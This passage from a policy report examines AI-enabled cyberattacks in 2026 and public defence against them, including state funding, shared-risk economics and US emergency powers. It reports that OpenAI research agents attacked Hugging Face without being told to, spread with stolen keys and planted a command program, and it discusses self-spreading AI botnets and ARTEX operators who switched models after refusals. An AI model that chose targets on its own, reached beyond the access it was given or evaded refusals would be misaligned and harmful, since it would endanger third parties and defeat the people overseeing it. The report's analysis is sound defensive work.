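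The new precautions did not prevent another lapse. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company wrote that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In July, staff had taken hours to begin stopping the tests. Someone still has to decide to give that order, and in June the people on call had decided against stopping. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically.

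### AI programs that spread by themselves

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned about self-spreading AI programs that could form a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that work together. Unlike WannaCry, such a program might keep spreading after each patch if it could find new vulnerabilities.

In the July breach, the agents chose a target nobody had given them, used each stolen key to reach further systems, and left a small program on Hugging Face's servers that fetched instructions from the agents. On 19 July, agents running a different research model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control of an OpenAI system.

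The models ran only on OpenAI's computers, and nothing in the company's account suggests that any of them copied its own files elsewhere. Spreading this way would have been difficult because a large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes and needs specialised chips to run at a useful speed. Most of the home computers and cameras in an ordinary botnet could not run one.

An attacker could avoid much of that difficulty by running an open-weight model on a few hijacked AI servers and using it to direct thousands of ordinary machines. But the July attack relied mainly on a model stronger than the open-weight ones then available, and OpenAI was paying for the computing. A self-spreading AI program that earns enough money to pay for its computing, or steals enough computing to keep running, is still a forecast. If one appeared, OpenAI's 35-second switch would reach only the copies on OpenAI's machines,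 and defenders would have to find and remove the others one by one.

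## The ARTEX intrusions, August to December 2026

In July 2026, the same month that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, a Chinese developer who goes by Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free tool that lets people direct AI agents to break into computers. It is meant for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. By August criminals were using it without permission, and by October so were groups that security companies link to the Chinese government.

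ARTEX runs on an outside AI model that the operator connects, such as one from DeepSeek, Anthropic or OpenAI. The operator then gives ARTEX a target and a goal. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, the system breaks the goal into smaller tasks and assigns them to agents, which carry them out with existing security tools. The agents decide for themselves what to do with each result and try another route when one fails.

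### Three campaigns and their victims

An attacker used ARTEX against South Korean banks from late September to early October 2026. The security company CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably one person in China who wanted money. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*, the attacker got into a loan enquiry service at one bank and an employee system at another. The FBI says the attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed personal information about roughly 67,000 people. CrowdStrike learned much of this because the attacker had left instructions and session records on a publicly readable server.

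A South Korean gang seems to have used ARTEX on a larger scale. Police arrested seven people suspected of attacking more than 90 organisations and stealing about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

The next case began with a supplier, the American software company ConnectWise, which sells a service that backs up the email and files organisations keep in Microsoft 365. Each customer gives the service permission to read and write its data without anybody signing in. Attackers obtained the service's own login credential, which worked for every customer that had given this permission (Help Net Security, *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access*, 2026). On 15 October they used the credential to enter one customer's account after another.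 Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state, and said the group had used ARTEX.

Press reports disagree widely about how many customers the attackers reached. Infobae's *Hackers vinculados a China usaron un sistema de IA* (2026) reported more than 2,250 breached companies in its headline, while Cybernews' *ConnectWise breach puts more than 300 companies' secrets at risk* reported over 300. Some accounts of an FBI alert describe access to 2,250 organisations, while other accounts of the same alert describe only attempted sign-ins.

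Microsoft wrote that the group had used ARTEX "to attempt to sign-in" to more than 2,250 customers' accounts, according to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*. Microsoft did not say how many attempts succeeded. Huntress, which monitors small and medium-sized businesses for intrusions, found sign-in activity from the attackers' address in almost 1,000 accounts and successful sign-ins in more than 300. It had confirmed unauthorised access to 162 of them. That number is a minimum, and a successful sign-in does not prove that the intruders took any data.

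The third campaign was espionage. CrowdStrike reported that Vapor Panda, a group it links to China, started using ARTEX on 17 October and targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telephone companies and American defence and semiconductor firms. CrowdStrike told CyberScoop with moderate confidence that about 70% of the targets, or roughly 140, were confirmed victims or showed signs of a successful intrusion. It confirmed further activity after the break-in at only nine of them, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike*.

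| Campaign | Targeted or attempted | Compromised |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean banks | Three banks named in press reports | Systems at two banks; data on about 67,000 people across the sector |
| ConnectWise customers | More than 2,250 attempted | 162 confirmed by Huntress; more than 300 with successful sign-ins |
| Vapor Panda | More than 200 targeted | Nine with confirmed activity after entry; about 140 confirmed or probable |

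Victims and security companies can also describe an intrusion differently. CrowdStrike said that Vapor Panda had read mailboxes at a Greek government body and reached its internal network. According to Newmoney's *Κυβερνοεπίθεση στα υπουργεία Εξωτερικών και Δικαιοσύνης*, Greece's cybersecurity authority said it had dealt effectively with attempts against the foreign and justice ministries, and its head called the attack "low-level". If the two accounts concern the same incident, they cannot both be right about how serious it was. CrowdStrike has a reason to stress the danger because it sells protection against such attacks, and a government has reasons to reassure the public.

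### What the US government has confirmed

The FBI issued its first alert about ARTEX on 13 November, saying attackers had used the tool since at least August against banks, governments, energy companies, health care and other sectors. Some had gone from choosing a target to having administrator access in under three hours. The FBI also said ARTEX let people with little technical skill run several complex attacks at once. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* notes that the alert did not name any hospital or government department that attackers had breached this way.

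On 30 November, CISA said in an alert about ARTEX and similar tools that it had responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. It did not say how many incidents there were or identify the agencies, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. On 5 December, the FBI announced that AI-assisted campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*.

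On 4 December The New York Times reported that officials suspected hackers linked to China of using ARTEX to break into US government systems, including those of the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police use to share warrants. This is the most alarming claim about the intrusions, and it remains unconfirmed. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that the FBI's November alert had not connected ARTEX with these breaches or blamed China for them. China denies involvement.

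### How much of the work the AI did

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to spy on companies and governments. TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses* reports that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in fewer than seven times at critical points. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic later concluded that the campaign stood out more for the software the attackers had built around the model than for their techniques. ARTEX is the same kind of software, but the criminals and spies who used it did not have to build it themselves.

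Nobody has published a comparable percentage for the ARTEX campaigns, but Check Point, another security company, found ten ARTEX installations whose owners had accidentally exposed their databases, including the instructions they had typed. Most operators set a goal and then did little except ask about progress. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that in one campaign to steal cryptocurrency, the agents exchanged 400,791 messages and produced 230 findings without further prompting.

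That campaign earned nothing, and its agents sometimes took a successful reply from a server as proof that they had stolen money. Another campaign cost between $700 and $1,500 in AI use. Its agents collected more than 300 of the certificates that developers use to approve iPhone apps, but only three were usable, according to Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026). A third operator's agents spent about five days on 13 websites that trade game accounts and took some 190,000 sets of login details, of which perhaps 6,000 still worked. So the agents could do nearly all the work of a break-in, but they were poor at judging whether it had succeeded. With costs this low, an operator can afford many failures.

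The spies supervised their agents more closely. Vapor Panda's operator gave instructions in Chinese at decision points, chose the targets and sometimes supplied old stolen keys. In an unrelated campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, attackers using a similar tool broke in by hand and spent a day looking around before they installed their agent. They controlled the network's administrator accounts three to four days after that, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

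AI's role in the ConnectWise attack is the hardest to determine. Between 10 and 14 October, Storm-0940's machines made more than 151,000 attempts to guess passwords at eight organisations, all of which failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. The attackers got in with the stolen credential, and nobody has publicly explained how they stole it. Huntress noticed that the sign-ins moved through customers in sorted order, a few seconds apart, and thought a script was working down a list. Such a script would not need AI. Microsoft did see agents exploring accounts and changing credentials after entry, so AI probably mattered more at that stage.

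Google's threat researchers said after the October campaigns that they had no evidence of hacking without human involvement, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. This fits the other findings if setting the goal counts as involvement, except for the Hugging Face breach, where nobody chose the target.

### Old methods, used faster

CISA said in its alert that these tools let attackers work faster and against more organisations, but do not change their techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. Britain's NCSC reached much the same judgement on 24 November, after recording a marked rise in such attacks since September. It said attackers were mostly exploiting neglected weaknesses such as default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like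 Tools*.

The evidence supports them. Microsoft and CrowdStrike, which observed the attacks from different vantage points, also describe familiar methods. Faster patching would therefore do little against most of these attacks.

But the judgement covers only the attacks that defenders have noticed, and ARTEX is easy to notice because it sends bursts of requests and touches nearly everything it finds. The NCSC said that such tools "trade stealth for speed" and warned that later ones might not. An attacker who used AI quietly, or with a new vulnerability, would be less likely to be counted. Most ARTEX users also chose cheap models, mainly DeepSeek's Flash family, rather than models close to those that solved AISI's hardest simulated network. The agencies' finding accurately describes the autumn of 2026 but gives little assurance about 2027.

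Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that a person typing commands managed up to 40 an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Many of ARTEX's commands are wasted, so the real gain in speed is smaller, but defenders have to sort through all of them.

### When many small attacks become a national problem

Most organisations used to have some protection because skilled attackers had more worthwhile targets. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that AI agents have removed that protection. Computing is cheap, so an attacker can now afford to examine a small firm's forgotten web pages as closely as a bank's. An agent working through a list of 5,000 utilities will reach even a town's water company that may never have interested a specialist.

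Even a victim that notices an intrusion has little time to respond. In a case Microsoft described, an agent went from searching public code for leaked secrets to taking data from a protected cloud store in five minutes. Roth points out that an alert may arrive in seconds, but the decision to switch off a working system can take an hour.

The number of specialists who help organisations recover from attacks is also limited. The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that during surges some organisations may struggle to get immediate help from the specialist firms they normally use. According to ITPro, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. That year ended just as ARTEX was spreading. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before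 the month was over. If a gang encrypted the records of 60 counties over one weekend, each attack would be an ordinary crime of the kind that police and contractors deal with every week, but most of the counties would find the contractors already busy.

Shared suppliers increase the number of organizations an attack can affect. More than 100,000 IT firms use ConnectWise's products, and each may serve dozens of clients. When ConnectWise suspended its backup service to contain the attack, customers lost access whether or not attackers had entered their accounts.

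None of this has yet caused a publicly known national emergency. Microsoft says most of Storm-0940's targeting failed, and Meyers says organisations with round-the-clock monitoring can still detect and stop these attacks. The danger is mainly to the many organisations without such monitoring.

### Why withdrawing the tool did not stop it

CrowdStrike published its findings about the South Korean banks on 7 October. The next day Autumn-27 took down the original code, condemned its misuse and denied any part in the attacks. Storm-0940 began guessing passwords two days after the takedown, and Vapor Panda started using ARTEX nine days after it.

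Other people had already copied the open-source code. By 24 November the security company Infrawatch had found more than 130 variants, and the number of ARTEX servers had risen sharply early that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, has claimed ownership of ARTEX and sells a "Pro" version. Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks.

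Investigators also cannot assume that every copy of ARTEX belongs to a criminal. Censys, which scans the internet, found 1,465 machines with an exposed ARTEX control panel in early November, but about 650 of them were in two blocks of identical machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* reports that only 155 of the 1,465 also ran another tool that Censys classes as a threat. Some of the rest presumably belong to legitimate security testers.

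Cutting off the AI model worked better in 2025, because the spies depended on Claude and Anthropic could close their accounts. ARTEX's users can change models. Three of the ten installations that Check Point examined were set up to use American models, and the only refusals the researchers saw came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The operator switched to a more permissive Chinese model. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*, Vapor Panda may have run models on its own machines, where no provider could cut off access.

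Attackers also steal access to commercial models. Amazon's decoy systems recorded ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. The largest campaign it saw searched for keys to AI services and used the stolen keys to get the computing needed to find more, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. This partly resembles the self-funding AI program that people fear, although the agents were working for human operators. Amazon could not verify the agents' reports of what they had achieved outside its decoys.

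ConnectWise had more success because it controlled application identities that the attackers relied on and could not replace. On 17 October it disabled seven of them, and it reported no successful activity in the environments it monitored after that morning. This could not undo changes the intruders had already made, so each customer had to search its own account for them. In one customer's account, Huntress found new credentials, valid until 2028, that somebody had added to two other trusted applications, one of them Huntress's own.

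## Nevada 2025 and Costa Rica 2022: why one state or one country cannot defend alone

Small firms often cannot recover from an attack like the one on ConnectWise without help, and the same can be true of governments. Nevada in 2025 and Costa Rica in 2022 both suffered ransomware attacks, in which intruders encrypt a victim's files and demand money to restore them. Both governments refused to pay and needed outside help to restore services.

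### Nevada's 28 days

On 14 May 2025 a Nevada state employee downloaded a fake version of a common system administration tool, which installed a backdoor into the network, according to Newsday's account of the state's after-action report. The attackers stayed in the network for 102 days. On 24 August they deleted backups and encrypted the servers that ran much of the state's software.

The attack on Nevada disrupted more than 60 agencies. On 25 August state offices closed to visitors, and websites and phone lines slowed or failed, although emergency calls still worked, according to the Nevada Governor's Office's *State Of Nevada Adjusts In-Person Services Today While Network Recovery Continues* (2025). Full recovery took 28 days. In *Nevada completes 28-day recovery from statewide cyber incident*, Meny (2025) credits plans and supplier contracts the state had prepared in advance, and says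 the state recovered about 90% of the affected data.

About 50 state employees worked 4,212 hours of overtime. Outside firms, including Microsoft and Mandiant, did much of the specialist work for $1.3 million, which the state's insurance paid. The FBI investigated, and CISA sent people to search the state's networks for intruders. Cameron Call, of the Las Vegas security company Blue Paladin, told Newsday that the state had been lucky and that the figure might leave out the economic cost of the shutdown. It probably does, since it covers what the state paid for repairs, not what residents and businesses lost while offices were closed.

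Nevada's agencies run their own systems but share some platforms. In a briefing to the state's homeland security commission, the Nevada Governor's Technology Office (2026) wrote that this made recovery harder, because technicians had to restore services in the right order. Nevada therefore faced a small version of the problem that countries face, in which many organisations make separate decisions about security but fail together.

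### Costa Rica's emergency

Costa Rica, a country of about five million people, fared much worse. On 17 April 2022 a largely Russian criminal gang called Conti attacked several government bodies, including the finance ministry, and took more than 672 gigabytes of data, according to CyberScoop's *White House announces $25 million in cybersecurity aid to Costa Rica*. The gang demanded $10 million, then $20 million. Rodrigo Chaves became president on 8 May and declared a national emergency the same day.

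In late May a second attack hit the social security fund, which also runs the public hospitals. Lawfare reports that the attacks disrupted digital services at the fund and the finance ministry for more than two months. *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, a case summary from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, reports that tax and customs systems stopped, teachers went unpaid, and health officials could not open medical records. It cites an estimate of $125 million in losses in the first 48 hours.

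Microsoft, the United States, Israel and Spain sent help to Costa Rica. In March 2023, almost a year after the first attack, the US government announced $25 million for cybersecurity, part of which would create a national centre to detect and respond to attacks (Watson, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on U.S. Cybersecurity Support*, 2023). The US Congress still had to approve the money. Albania had received $50 million after an attack linked to Iran (Axios, *U.S. grants Costa Rica $25M to bolster cybersecurity efforts*, 2023). Small countries can get this kind of help, but another country's politicians decide whether and when it comes.

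### What AI adds

Neither attack needed AI. Nevada's attackers spent three months inside the network without anyone stopping them, so working faster would have gained them little.

Speed matters more where defenders are monitoring their networks. In May 2026 Colin Ahern, New York's director of security and intelligence, told a congressional hearing about similar intrusions at two county governments. The county that used the state's monitoring service went from detection to confirmed clean-up in 37 minutes, while the county without it took two days to clean up. Against attackers as fast as some of those using ARTEX, a county with monitoring still has a chance, but one without it has almost none.

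AI agents could also attack many governments at once, and the outside firms that helped Nevada might then have nobody left to send.

### What a single government lacks

The most obvious shortages are of money and staff. Darby (2026), Tennessee's chief information officer, told the hearing that many of the state's local governments have no dedicated technology staff, and that some rely on part-time workers to run the systems behind emergency services. Tennessee received about $21 million in federal cybersecurity grants over four rounds and could have used several times as much. More money would help if the state could find people to hire.

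A state that kept all its own computers secure could still lose its residents' data through a supplier it shares with other states. Conduent, which processes benefits for many states, suffered a breach in early 2025 that exposed the personal data of more than 25 million people. A breach at PowerSchool, which sells software for student records, exposed data on 60 million students and 10 million teachers. States can write security requirements into their contracts, but they often cannot see whether a supplier meets them.

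The attackers are also usually out of reach. Nevada's police can investigate a crime and its courts can try a suspect, but a Nevada warrant has no force in Russia. Costa Rica has the same problem. The United States can do more. It offered a reward of up to $10 million for information about Conti's leaders, which Costa Rica could hardly have afforded, and it can impose sanctions and seize servers. But Ahern described Russia as the main safe haven for ransomware gangs, so these measures have not solved the problem either.

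States cannot buy foreign intelligence. Warren Sponholtz, Florida's chief information officer, told the same hearing that federal agencies have a national view no state can replicate. They can see a campaign that has reached three states and warn a fourth. The witnesses wanted federal money, which gave them a reason to stress this, but Florida's Republican government and New York's Democratic one agreed on it. Their argument is also hard to dispute, since no state has its own foreign intelligence service.

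Neither Nevada nor Costa Rica can make a software company fix a vulnerability faster. Large states have some influence. For example, New York has passed a law that requires developers of the most advanced AI models to test the models' hacking abilities before release and to report when someone uses a model to attack critical infrastructure. Costa Rica could pass the same law, but a company might stop selling there. Even New York's power is uncertain, because President Trump and some members of Congress have tried to limit state AI laws through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

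### The economics of shared risk

An organisation can sensibly leave itself unprotected even when everyone would be better off if all organisations were protected. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) shows when this happens, starting with airlines. An airline that checks every bag can still lose a plane to a bomb in luggage transferred from an airline that does not.

Suppose eleven organisations, perhaps ten counties and a hospital, share a supplier through which a breach at one can reach the others. Protection costs each organisation $0.8 million a year, and a breach costs $10 million. Each year, an unprotected organisation has a 10% chance of being breached directly and a 5% chance of passing a breach on to any given one of the others. Protection stops an organisation from being breached directly and from passing a breach on, but it does not stop a breach that arrives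 from another organisation.

If the other ten organisations all protect themselves, protecting a county as well removes its 10% chance of losing $10 million. That saves the county $1 million on average, so paying $0.8 million for protection is worthwhile.

Now suppose none of the other ten buys protection. The chance that none of them passes a breach to the county is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. In the other 40% of years, the county suffers a breach whether or not it bought protection, and a second breach in the same year adds no cost in this example. Protection helps only in the remaining 60% of years, so it saves about $0.6 million, less than its $0.8 million price.

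| Unprotected neighbours, out of ten | Average yearly saving from protection | Worth $0.8 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 million | Yes |
| 4 | $0.81 million | Just |
| 5 | $0.77 million | No |
| 10 | $0.60 million | No |

This gives the two stable outcomes that Kunreuther and Heal describe for identical organisations, in which either everyone protects or nobody does. If everyone protects, each spends $0.8 million a year. If nobody does, each has a 46% chance of a breach every year, for an expected loss of $4.6 million. The eleven together are then about $42 million a year worse off, even though not protecting is the cheapest choice for each of them when the others don't protect. Kunreuther and Heal also found that the incentive to protect can approach zero as the number of unprotected neighbours grows. In this example, protection would save the county only about $77,000 if it had 50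 unprotected neighbours.

A subsidy of a little over $0.2 million to each of six organisations, about $1.2 million in total, would be enough to get all eleven to protect themselves. Once any six have protection, each of the other five has only four unprotected neighbours, and protection becomes worth buying. When all eleven have it, each has a reason to keep it, so the subsidy could end. A rule requiring all eleven to protect themselves would also work.

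This is a stronger argument for minimum standards and subsidies than for emergency powers. The harm comes from budget decisions that organisations make long before an attack, and an official who takes over a county's network during the attack cannot undo them. Emergency powers might still be justified for an attack that gets past good defences, but that needs a separate argument.

The numbers are invented. In real cases, nobody knows the true probabilities, and organisations differ in size. If protection cost $1.1 million, no organisation would ever buy it on its own, though all eleven would still gain if everyone did, so the subsidy or rule would have to be permanent. A badly written standard might also get counties to fill in forms without making them safer.

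### What American states have lost since 2025

Much of the federal help for states worked like the subsidy in the example, and a good deal of it has ended. The largest loss is probably federal funding for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which warns state and local governments about threats and provides security services. CISA helped pay for MS-ISAC for nearly 20 years, and MS-ISAC served more than 17,000 organisations, according to the National Association of Counties' *Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) loses federal funding*. CISA's agreement with the non-profit that runs it ended on 30 September 2025.

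MS-ISAC now charges for membership. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told the May hearing that MS-ISAC and its sister centre for election offices were expected to lose about two-thirds of their state and local members, mostly smaller and poorer ones. These organisations are the least likely to protect themselves without help, and in the example above each would be an unprotected neighbour to the rest.

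Jain gave an example of what the loss can mean. When Russian-linked bomb threats targeted polling places in 2024, CISA and the election centre warned officials in advance. When threats targeted New Jersey polling places in 2025, CISA issued no public guidance and did not open its operations room. The comparison is imperfect because only the 2024 election was presidential. Congress has since directed new money to election security, but two Democratic lawmakers complained in September that the administration had not distributed $39.6 million of it, according to NPR's *Democrats demand Homeland Security officials fund election security ahead of midterms* (2026).

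The main federal grant programme for state and local cybersecurity expired in September 2025. The House of Representatives passed a bill to fund it through 2033, but the Senate has not passed it, according to Quinlan (2026) in *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities*. StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026) reports that in November officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still asking Congress to renew the programme.

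For a time the government also barred states from spending these grants on MS-ISAC. Maine turned down about $130,000 because of the new conditions. The government has since dropped the ban on membership fees, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*. This mainly helps states that still have grant money.

A 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats has lapsed twice since autumn 2025. In September Congress extended it only into early December 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Senator Rand Paul has held up a longer renewal over free speech concerns. Industry groups say a new Treasury clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, set up in response to AI, depends on the law.

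CISA's loss of a third of its staff has affected the states too. Ahern said New York now gets less and lower-quality intelligence from the agency, and fewer classified briefings. CISA did not receive early access to Claude Mythos Preview when other agencies did, and it had not replaced its chief AI officer, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*. The hiring CISA has announced since then may reverse some of these losses.

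### The case for states carrying more

The Trump administration thinks states should do more of this work themselves. In a March 2025 executive order, it said that states, local governments and individuals manage preparedness best, with federal support. CISA said that ending support for MS-ISAC would save money and remove duplication. In *CISA Strengthens Commitment to SLTT Governments*, the agency announced a "new model" that replaces the old arrangement with grants, free tools and expert advice for state and local governments.

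This argument has some merit, because a state knows its own systems better than Washington does, and one that relies on free federal services may never build its own. Axios notes that some experts doubted how well CISA protected critical infrastructure even before the cuts. But the grants that CISA offered as part of the new model came from the programme whose authority expired that same month. CISA still offers free tools and advice, though it has fewer people to provide them.

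Some states have made progress. In Tennessee, local organisations that completed a national security survey three years in a row improved their scores by 19.2% on average, and school districts improved by more than 30%. The scores are self-assessed, and the organisations that took part for all three years were probably the keenest. Tennessee also paid for much of the work with federal grants, and it signed up nearly 300 local organisations to MS-ISAC. Its gains are good evidence that a state can organise local defence, and also that federal subsidies help. The survey has since closed, according to Ahern.

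Local governments in New York reported 14 ransomware attacks in 2023, when the state began providing shared security services, and none in the first four months of 2026. The 2023 rate would have produced about five in four months. The drop is probably real, because New York has since made reporting compulsory, though gangs may also have moved on to other targets. Florida has spent $85 million of its own money over three funding rounds on security tools for local governments.

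Texas has gone furthest in building a separate cyber agency. In 2025 it created the Texas Cyber Command, based in San Antonio, with about $135 million for its first two years. The agency took over cyber defence from the state's general technology department. Texas has about ten times as many people as Nevada, which could hardly support an agency this size.

States can also call on the National Guard. In July 2025 a cyberattack forced St. Paul, Minnesota, to shut down its networks. Governor Tim Walz sent in the Guard's cyber specialists, saying the attack was more than the city and its contractors could handle. St. Paul refused to pay the ransom and had about 3,500 employees reset their passwords in person. The Guard worked well there, but the federal government pays for much of its training and equipment, and many of its cyber specialists have civilian jobs in the same field. Calling them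 up during a nationwide attack could take them away from other victims.

These examples show that a state with enough money and a few years can deal with most ordinary attacks. They are much weaker evidence that states can manage without shared warnings, or that a poor state can do what Texas did. Darby also asked Congress for emergency money that arrives in days rather than months, because the existing federal response fund opens only after a significant incident declaration.

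### Countries that depend on other countries' AI

Countries have powers that states lack, including intelligence agencies and control of their borders, but most depend on foreign companies for the best AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, and that all 50 top-ranked models come from the two countries. In June 2026 a US order led Anthropic to cut off foreign users, including those in allied countries, from its newest models at short notice.

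American states have a milder version of this problem. Ahern complained that state defenders have few ways to get the models that federal agencies and large companies already use. In May, fourteen states, led by New York, asked AI companies to take their needs into account.

Most countries cannot realistically build a rival model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections of one to three billion dollars to train a single leading model by late 2027, and the cost keeps rising. They recommend that smaller countries run open-weight models on computers they control. Such a system would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and no foreign government could switch it off.

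It would be a weaker system, though. When British and American government testers ran models through AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, finished in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models finished in six or seven. Much defensive work, such as sorting alerts and deciding what to patch first, does not need the best model, but finding a new vulnerability before an attacker does probably needs something close to it.

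Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the danger is mostly in the future, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings. A country with little money should therefore fix its passwords and backups before it buys AI chips. They also warn that the United States was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, so they advise countries to keep their own copies of the models they rely on.

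Countries can also share people. The European Union's Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, created a cybersecurity reserve of private companies contracted to respond to serious incidents. A member country that cannot cope can ask for the reserve's help, as can some countries outside the EU. Costa Rica had no such arrangement in 2022 and had to ask friendly governments for help after the attack had started.

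The reserve is small. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received €36 million to run it for three years, or €12 million a year for 27 countries. That would pay for roughly ten recoveries like Nevada's each year, which is plenty if only one or two members need help at a time. The law sets out how to rank simultaneous requests, but ranking them does not add responders.

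## What US law allows in a worst-case attack

Unlike Europe's reserve, which can send help but not give orders, the US government can give some orders in an emergency. Congress created these powers one industry at a time, so what officials can do depends mostly on who the victim is. A hypothetical case shows the differences.

The attack begins on a Friday evening in January. Thousands of AI agents, working for an unknown operator, use leaked passwords and known vulnerabilities to break into organisations across the country. By noon on Saturday, two large power companies have lost control of some substations, and a small city has lost electricity. A company that pipes fuel to the East Coast has shut its pipeline as a precaution. Three banks cannot process payments, and 200 water utilities are running their pumps by hand. Sixty hospitals cannot open patient records, most of them because attackers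 broke into the one company that hosts those records. Five state governments have closed their offices.

### How much of this has already happened

No attack has hit all these targets at once, but attackers have hit most of them separately. The closest precedent involves water utilities, which run pumps and valves with programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that staff can often operate remotely. On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers hit such equipment at more than 30 utilities in Minnesota. The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) reports that the city of Braham asked residents to use less water when its plant stopped, while Plymouth ran its system by hand. The Braham plant was down for only a few hours.

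By 30 July, 27 utilities in at least seven states had reported attacks to the FBI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *White House Launches Pilot Program in Texas* (2026). Some lost water pressure or suffered flooding. Low pressure is a health risk because it can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, as Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) explains.

Federal agencies had warned on 7 April 2026 that Iran-linked hackers were attacking controllers at water, energy and government sites. The hackers had changed what operators saw on their screens, and some victims had suffered disruption and financial losses, according to a law firm's summary in National Law Review (2026).

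On 19 August five agencies issued a second warning, NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). They said attackers were using AI to write scripts that could read and change Siemens controllers, and were disguising the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. They also said AI had greatly reduced the skill and time this took. The agencies judged that the attackers were mostly studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later.

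The August warning is good evidence that AI makes industrial equipment easier to attack, but it does not show that AI caused the July attacks. The July attackers targeted a different manufacturer's controllers, according to FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota*. They mostly found devices open to the internet and changed the passwords, which takes little skill.

CISA now advises operators to prepare for something close to the invented weekend. Through its CI Fortify initiative, announced in May 2026, it tells them to expect that in a conflict attackers will already be inside their control systems, and that telephone lines, the internet and outside help may all be gone. It says operators should be able to disconnect their equipment from other networks and keep essential services running for weeks or months, and should practise rebuilding systems and working by hand. CISA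 cannot make a utility follow this advice, although an article by a security company's employee in POWER (2026), an electricity trade magazine, describes these measures as requirements.

### The national plan and its severity scale

In July 2016, President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 41 set up the federal system for handling serious cyber incidents. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, released later that year, divides the work among CISA, the FBI and the intelligence agencies. Officials rate each incident on a six-level scale.

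| Level | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0, baseline | White | Unconfirmed or trivial |
| 1, low | Green | Unlikely to affect public health or safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations, civil liberties or public confidence |
| 2, medium | Yellow | May affect them |
| 3, high | Orange | Likely to have a demonstrable effect on them |
| 4, severe | Red | Likely to have a significant effect on them |
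| 5, emergency | Black | Imminent threat to large-scale critical infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or American lives |

Officials treat incidents at level 3 or above as significant. A 2024 draft of a new plan would apply to incidents at level 2 and above, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Unveils New National Cyber Incident Response Plan*. The comment period has closed, but CISA does not appear to have published a final version.

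By noon on Saturday, the hypothetical attack would almost certainly be rated black. That rating brings in more senior officials and more staff, but it gives no one any legal power they would lack under a green rating.

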